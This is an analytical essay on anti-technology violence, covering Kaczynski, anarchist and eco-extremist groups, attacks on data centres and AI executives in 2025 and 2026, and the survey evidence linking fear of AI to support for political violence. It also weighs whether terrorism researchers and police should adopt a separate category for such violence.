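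The rate of one in 2,900 is less informative than it looks, because the total depends on how many minor offences the researcher includes. But thousands of illegal acts with almost no killings suggest that most of these activists did not want to kill. Fleming attributes this partly to their belief that life is sacred. Kaczynski, by contrast, saw nature as a violent struggle in which killing was normal. Fleming still thinks some environmentalists will probably turn to lethal violence in future.

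Loadenthal's figures cannot show how common anti-technology violence is, because they include incidents from other movements and end in 2010. Any total also depends heavily on whom one includes. Kaczynski killed three people, while self-described eco-fascists murdered 84 in shootings at Christchurch, El Paso and Buffalo between 2019 and 2022. Counting the shootings as attacks on technology would be misleading, because the killers chose Muslims, Latinos and black Americans as victims, as other far-right terrorists do.

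### Anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists

CLODO, a French group whose members said they worked with computers, attacked computer companies around Toulouse between 1980 and 1983. The members argued that governments and employers used computers to keep files on people and control them. They killed nobody, and the police never identified them.

Lubrano at first mapped only two violent milieus, insurrectionary anarchists and radical environmentalists. The table compares the three he now distinguishes.

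| Milieu | Main complaint about technology | Example of violence |
|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionary anarchists | It helps the state and a technical elite to watch and control everyone | Wounded the head of a nuclear engineering company in Italy in 2012 |
| Eco-extremists | It destroys wild nature, which has to defend itself | Claimed 48 attacks, mostly in Latin America |
| Eco-fascists | It cuts the tie between a people and its land | Attacks on phone masts, as well as racist shootings |

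The classification is useful for comparing motives but harder to apply to particular attacks. In Britain in 2020, for example, people damaged dozens of phone masts, many apparently because of a rumour that 5G spread Covid. Someone could believe that rumour without being a fascist or objecting to any other technology.

Individualists Tending Towards the Wild (ITS, from its Spanish initials), a network that emerged in Mexico in 2011, has claimed 48 attacks. In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) attributes to ITS the killing of a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 and a bomb sent in 2017 to the home of the head of Codelco, Chile's state copper company. He thinks the network's activity has declined in recent years.

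ITS may not have carried out all 48 attacks it claimed. In 2017, the network claimed to have killed a young woman on the campus of Mexico's national university, but a court later convicted her boyfriend of the murder. ITS had an obvious motive to exaggerate, since taking credit for other people's crimes makes a small network seem much larger. The Italian case is better established, because in 2013 a court convicted two anarchists of the shooting.

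Kaczynski did not want most of his admirers in these circles. He quarrelled with the anarchist John Zerzan, who thought racism and sexism mattered as well as technology. In a 2020 essay he called eco-fascism an "aberrant branch of leftism" and wrote that opponents of technology should promote the blending of races. His admirers could ignore these disagreements and still use his critique of industrial society.

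### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Much more has been proved about some of the best-known recent cases than about others, so the table separates the events from what attackers, police or reporters have said about them.

| Date and place | What happened | What people claim or allege |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Meudon, France | Arson at the building site of an AI data centre | Anarchists claimed the attack and accused the owner, Equinix, of helping with surveillance and war |
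| January 2026, Berlin | Sabotage cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses | An anarchist network, Vulkangruppe, claimed it as an attack on fossil fuels and AI data centres |
| 3 April 2026, Rome | Police arrested a 26-year-old man | They accuse him of preparing terrorism inspired by Kaczynski |
| 6 April 2026, Indianapolis | A shooting at a city councillor's home | Reports link it to a dispute over a planned data centre |
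| 10 April 2026, San Francisco | A firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home | Police arrested a man hours later and accuse him of trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters too |

The motive given for the Berlin power cut comes from an anonymous statement, though the power cut itself is not in doubt. Vulkangruppe's name has appeared on at least 13 attacks since 2011, fewer than one a year. The most expensive stopped production at Tesla's factory outside Berlin for several days in 2024. Tesla estimated its losses at several hundred million euros, though as the victim it had some reason to choose a high figure.

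The motive for the shooting at a councillor's house in Indianapolis is less certain. Lubrano says only that the shooting was reportedly linked to the data centre. Even if it was, the shooter may have objected to a local building project rather than to technology in general.

The man accused of attacking Altman's home reportedly carried a manifesto about the dangers of AI. Months earlier, he had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. According to Lubrano, the manifesto argued that anyone who urges others to kill must set an example. Lubrano words this quotation differently in two articles, so only its general meaning is reliable. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026), published in June, still described the man as accused, not convicted.

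The Rome case is an alleged plot, not an attack. The suspect ran an Instagram account about returning to nature, which had more than 200,000 followers, and allegedly used it to encourage violence. The number of followers is worrying, but many of them probably followed the account for its nature content.

Lubrano divides anti-technology attacks by target. Some attackers target executives or researchers, hoping to inspire imitators. Others target power lines, railways or data centres, hoping to damage the system that depends on them. Attacks on infrastructure mostly affect people who have nothing to do with the supposed enemy. An attack in Berlin left 45,000 households without electricity in the middle of winter. Another, during the 2025 Cannes Film Festival, affected about 160,000 homes, although the attackers said they were also aiming at technology factories. Sabotage of French railways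 at the opening of the 2024 Olympics disrupted the journeys of about 800,000 passengers.

Motives often overlap. In spring 2025, anarchists called for attacks on Tesla, and dealerships were burned or damaged in several European cities. The anarchists objected to surveillance and to environmental claims they considered false, but many other people were protesting against Tesla at the time because Elon Musk was working for the American government. Unless the attackers explained themselves, the damage alone didn't show whether they opposed technology or Musk.

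### Whether attacks are increasing

Lubrano thinks anti-technology violence has been quietly escalating for about fifteen years. His timeline includes five incidents from 3 to 10 April 2026. This cluster is alarming, but it does not establish a long-term trend. He also says that many attacks go unnoticed and that nobody has compiled a comprehensive database of them. Part of the apparent increase may come from better reporting, especially after the attack on Altman made journalists look for similar cases.

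Europol's figures are also inconclusive. Left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46 percent of completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in Europe in 2023, 26 percent in 2024 and 36 percent in 2025. These are shares, so the rise in 2025 could have come from a fall in other kinds of terrorism. They also include anarchist attacks unrelated to technology. Lubrano notes that the left-wing and anarchist attacks mostly damaged property and seldom hurt anyone.

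The Carnegie Endowment's *Political Violence in the US* says that American violence is growing over issues that are not clearly left-wing or right-wing, such as fear of AI. The Altman and Indianapolis cases fit that description, if the reports about their motives are correct. Two cases justify precautions by officials and executives, but they are far too few to estimate a rate of increase.

### Fear of technology and support for violence

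Surveys can reach many more people than the few who commit attacks. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults.

A robust effect can be small. If 20 percent of frightened people and 18 percent of everyone else supported political violence, large enough surveys would keep finding the difference, although it would have little practical importance.

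The association also does not show that fear of technology makes people support violence. People who already distrust companies and the government may be more likely both to fear AI and to approve of attacks. Age could also explain part of the link, since Carnegie reports that young Americans support violence more than older ones, and Lubrano mentions reports that young people are especially angry or worried about AI. Researchers can adjust for age, but they cannot measure everything that might affect both attitudes. An experiment could do better by giving randomly chosen people frightening information about AI and comparing their answers with those of people who read something else.

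The University of California, Davis, has surveyed Americans about political violence in general since 2022. *Views on Democracy and Political Violence in the United States in 2025*, based on 8,248 respondents, reports that the proportion who thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political objectives rose from 32.3 percent in 2024 to 35.6 percent in 2025. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans' views on political violence* (2026) reasonably describes attitudes as largely stable, since strong personal willingness to take part did not change.

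The finding that a third of the population supports violence for at least one objective depends on how many objectives are listed. If a different 2 percent of people supported violence for each of 20 objectives, 40 percent would support it for at least one. Far fewer people say they would act themselves. Pear (2026), in *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, reports that fewer than 3 percent of 8,620 adults in 2022 were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political purposes.

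Even 3 percent would be about 8 million American adults, far more than the number who attack anyone. Some respondents probably answered carelessly, and others may have imagined an extreme situation such as a civil war. Such surveys are therefore better for tracking changes in opinion than for predicting the number of attacks.

Kleinfeld (2026) writes in *Good News on Political Violence* that support for political violence fell on 51 of 53 measures in the Davis group's latest survey, in mid-2026. The group has followed more than 7,500 people for four years, so a change in who was interviewed is unlikely to explain the fall, though people who drop out may differ from those who stay.

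Opinion of AI worsened over the same period, according to GNET. If fear of technology were a major cause of support for political violence, one might have expected that support to rise rather than fall. Other events may have hidden the effect of this fear, and a general fall could also hide a small group that was becoming more extreme. Kleinfeld, who studies political violence, finds a little evidence that people have moved their anger from politicians to data centres, but thinks this explains only a small part of the change.

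### Whether governments should use a separate category

Researchers who compile terrorism databases have usually filed anti-technology attacks under anarchism, environmentalism or the far right. Lubrano wants them to go back and identify these attacks, and he cites Kaczynski as a case they have often misclassified. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* similarly argues that the older classification is no longer enough, because AI is creating the conditions for political violence with specifically anti-technology aims.

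Lubrano's *Beyond Misuse*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center, offers a reason to expect anti-technology violence. When an AI system harms someone, for instance by wrongly refusing a benefit, it may be impossible to say who was responsible. The paper cites research suggesting that this "accountability gap" directs anger at executives and buildings because they are visible. The explanation is plausible but untested. It may also exaggerate what is new about AI, since the Yorkshire croppers knew who owned the shearing frames and still murdered a mill owner.

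A separate category would help researchers count cases only if they agreed on what belonged in it. Lubrano's category covers violent attackers who believe that technology forms one system that threatens the existence of humanity and the planet. Several cases on his list may not qualify. The Indianapolis shooting may have been about one building, and Altman's alleged attacker seems to have feared AI rather than electricity or cars. If researchers include everyone who attacks a technology company for any reason, they will get a larger total but learn little about the ideology.

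The greater danger is that police would use the category to look for people with suspicious opinions. Millions of people fear AI or oppose a data centre near their homes. Suppose a million people strongly oppose AI and ten of them would attack someone. A screening method that classified 99 percent of people correctly would find all or nearly all of the ten, but would also flag about 10,000 peaceful critics.

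Wanting to abolish modern technology is not enough to identify someone as dangerous. The Lowy Institute describes a group called Anti-Tech Revolution that wants to dismantle the whole technological system by legal, nonviolent means. Lubrano warns that treating such critics as extremists could confirm their belief that the authorities use technology to repress people, and so push some of them towards violence.

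Official labels can also serve political purposes. In April 1995, many on the American left blamed Republicans and the gun lobby for the Oklahoma City bombing. When newspapers published Kaczynski's essay that September, conservative commentators retaliated by blaming environmentalists, and one compared the essay to a book by Vice President Al Gore. Fleming thinks the habit of calling Kaczynski an ecoterrorist comes largely from that quarrel.

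The same thing could easily happen again. The American government's latest counter-terrorism strategy makes countering far-left terrorism a top priority. Lubrano objects that this would lead investigators to overlook eco-fascists and people who belong to no movement. Critics of AI companies also have reason to doubt that the government would apply a new label fairly. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* reports that Musk and the heads of Apple and Nvidia accompanied President Trump to China in May 2026.

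A database of attacks carries much less risk than a police list of suspects, if it starts from crimes rather than beliefs. Its compilers could record separately what happened, who claimed it and what a court found. They would then list the murder at the Mexican university as falsely claimed by ITS, and the Indianapolis shooting as an attack on an official, with no motive yet proved.
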